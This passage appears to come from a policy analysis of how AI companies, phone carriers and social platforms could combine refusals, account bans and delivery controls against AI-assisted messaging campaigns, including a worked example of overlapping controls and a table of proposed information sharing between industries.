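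Detection could become harder as more ordinary people post AI-written text. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed their campaigns among AI-simulated channels, every detection method failed. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaigns no longer stood out.

### How much remains when controls combine

Suppose refusals stop a share *r* of campaigns and delivery controls block a share *b* of the messages from the rest. If the two work independently, the share of messages that still arrives is (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*). With *r* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, that is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

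In practice, a sender who knows how to avoid a refusal may also know how to avoid a carrier's filter. Imagine 100 campaigns of equal size, half of them run by skilled senders:

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns planned | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Stopped by refusals | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Campaigns launched | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Share of messages blocked | 20% | 80% | |
| Equivalent campaigns delivered | 40 | 6 | 46 |

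Refusals still stop 20% of campaigns, and delivery controls alone would still block half the messages from all 100 campaigns. But with both in place, 46% of the messages arrive instead of 40%, because refusals mostly stop campaigns that the delivery controls would have caught anyway. Adding refusals to delivery controls therefore reduces the share of messages that arrive by only four percentage points, from 50% to 46%.

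The combination works better if each control catches senders that the other misses. If the AI companies stopped 20 of the skilled campaigns instead, only 34% of the messages would arrive. Account bans may sometimes work this way, since investigators have found well-organised operations whose social media accounts looked ordinary.

### Who can apply the controls and what they need to share

| Control | Who can apply it | Useful information from others |
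|---|---|---|
| Checking a caller's identity, number and recording | Calling services and originating providers | Names and numbers of customers that other providers have dropped |
| Closing text registrations and SIM cards early | Gateways and carriers | Reports about the same sender from other networks |
| Removing linked accounts | Social platforms | Account names and websites from AI companies |
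| Limiting contact with strangers | Social platforms and messaging apps | None, because they can count the contacts themselves |
| Refusing requests and banning customers | AI companies | Examples of the campaign's messages |

The FCC can order phone companies to make checks, but it doesn't run the social platforms or decide what AI models refuse. Cooperation among the three industries would therefore require agreements or new laws.

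AI companies already give platforms some of the information they need. To help carriers, AI companies would also have to pass on any phone numbers, text gateways or calling services that a banned customer mentioned, along with sample scripts. Carriers and gateways could send back the wording of reported texts, the sending numbers and the times. An AI company could then search for the customer who wrote the texts. Platforms could share the phone numbers and internet addresses behind the accounts they remove, which would help carriers find the SIM farms that supplied the numbers.

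Recordings would be especially useful. The FCC cites an analysis in which Pindrop, a company that detects fake voices, identified ElevenLabs' software from the sound of the fake Biden call. If the industry's traceback group sent suspicious recordings directly to voice-cloning companies, those companies could look for the customer while investigators were still tracing the call.

The companies could share information only about senders they have already investigated, without exchanging everyone's private messages. They could also state the evidence for each match and delete the records after a fixed period. A mistake would still be more serious than it is now, because a lawful group could lose its phone numbers, social media accounts and AI tools in the same week over one wrong report. Each company should therefore check the evidence itself before acting, and a sender should be able to get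 an error corrected everywhere with one appeal.
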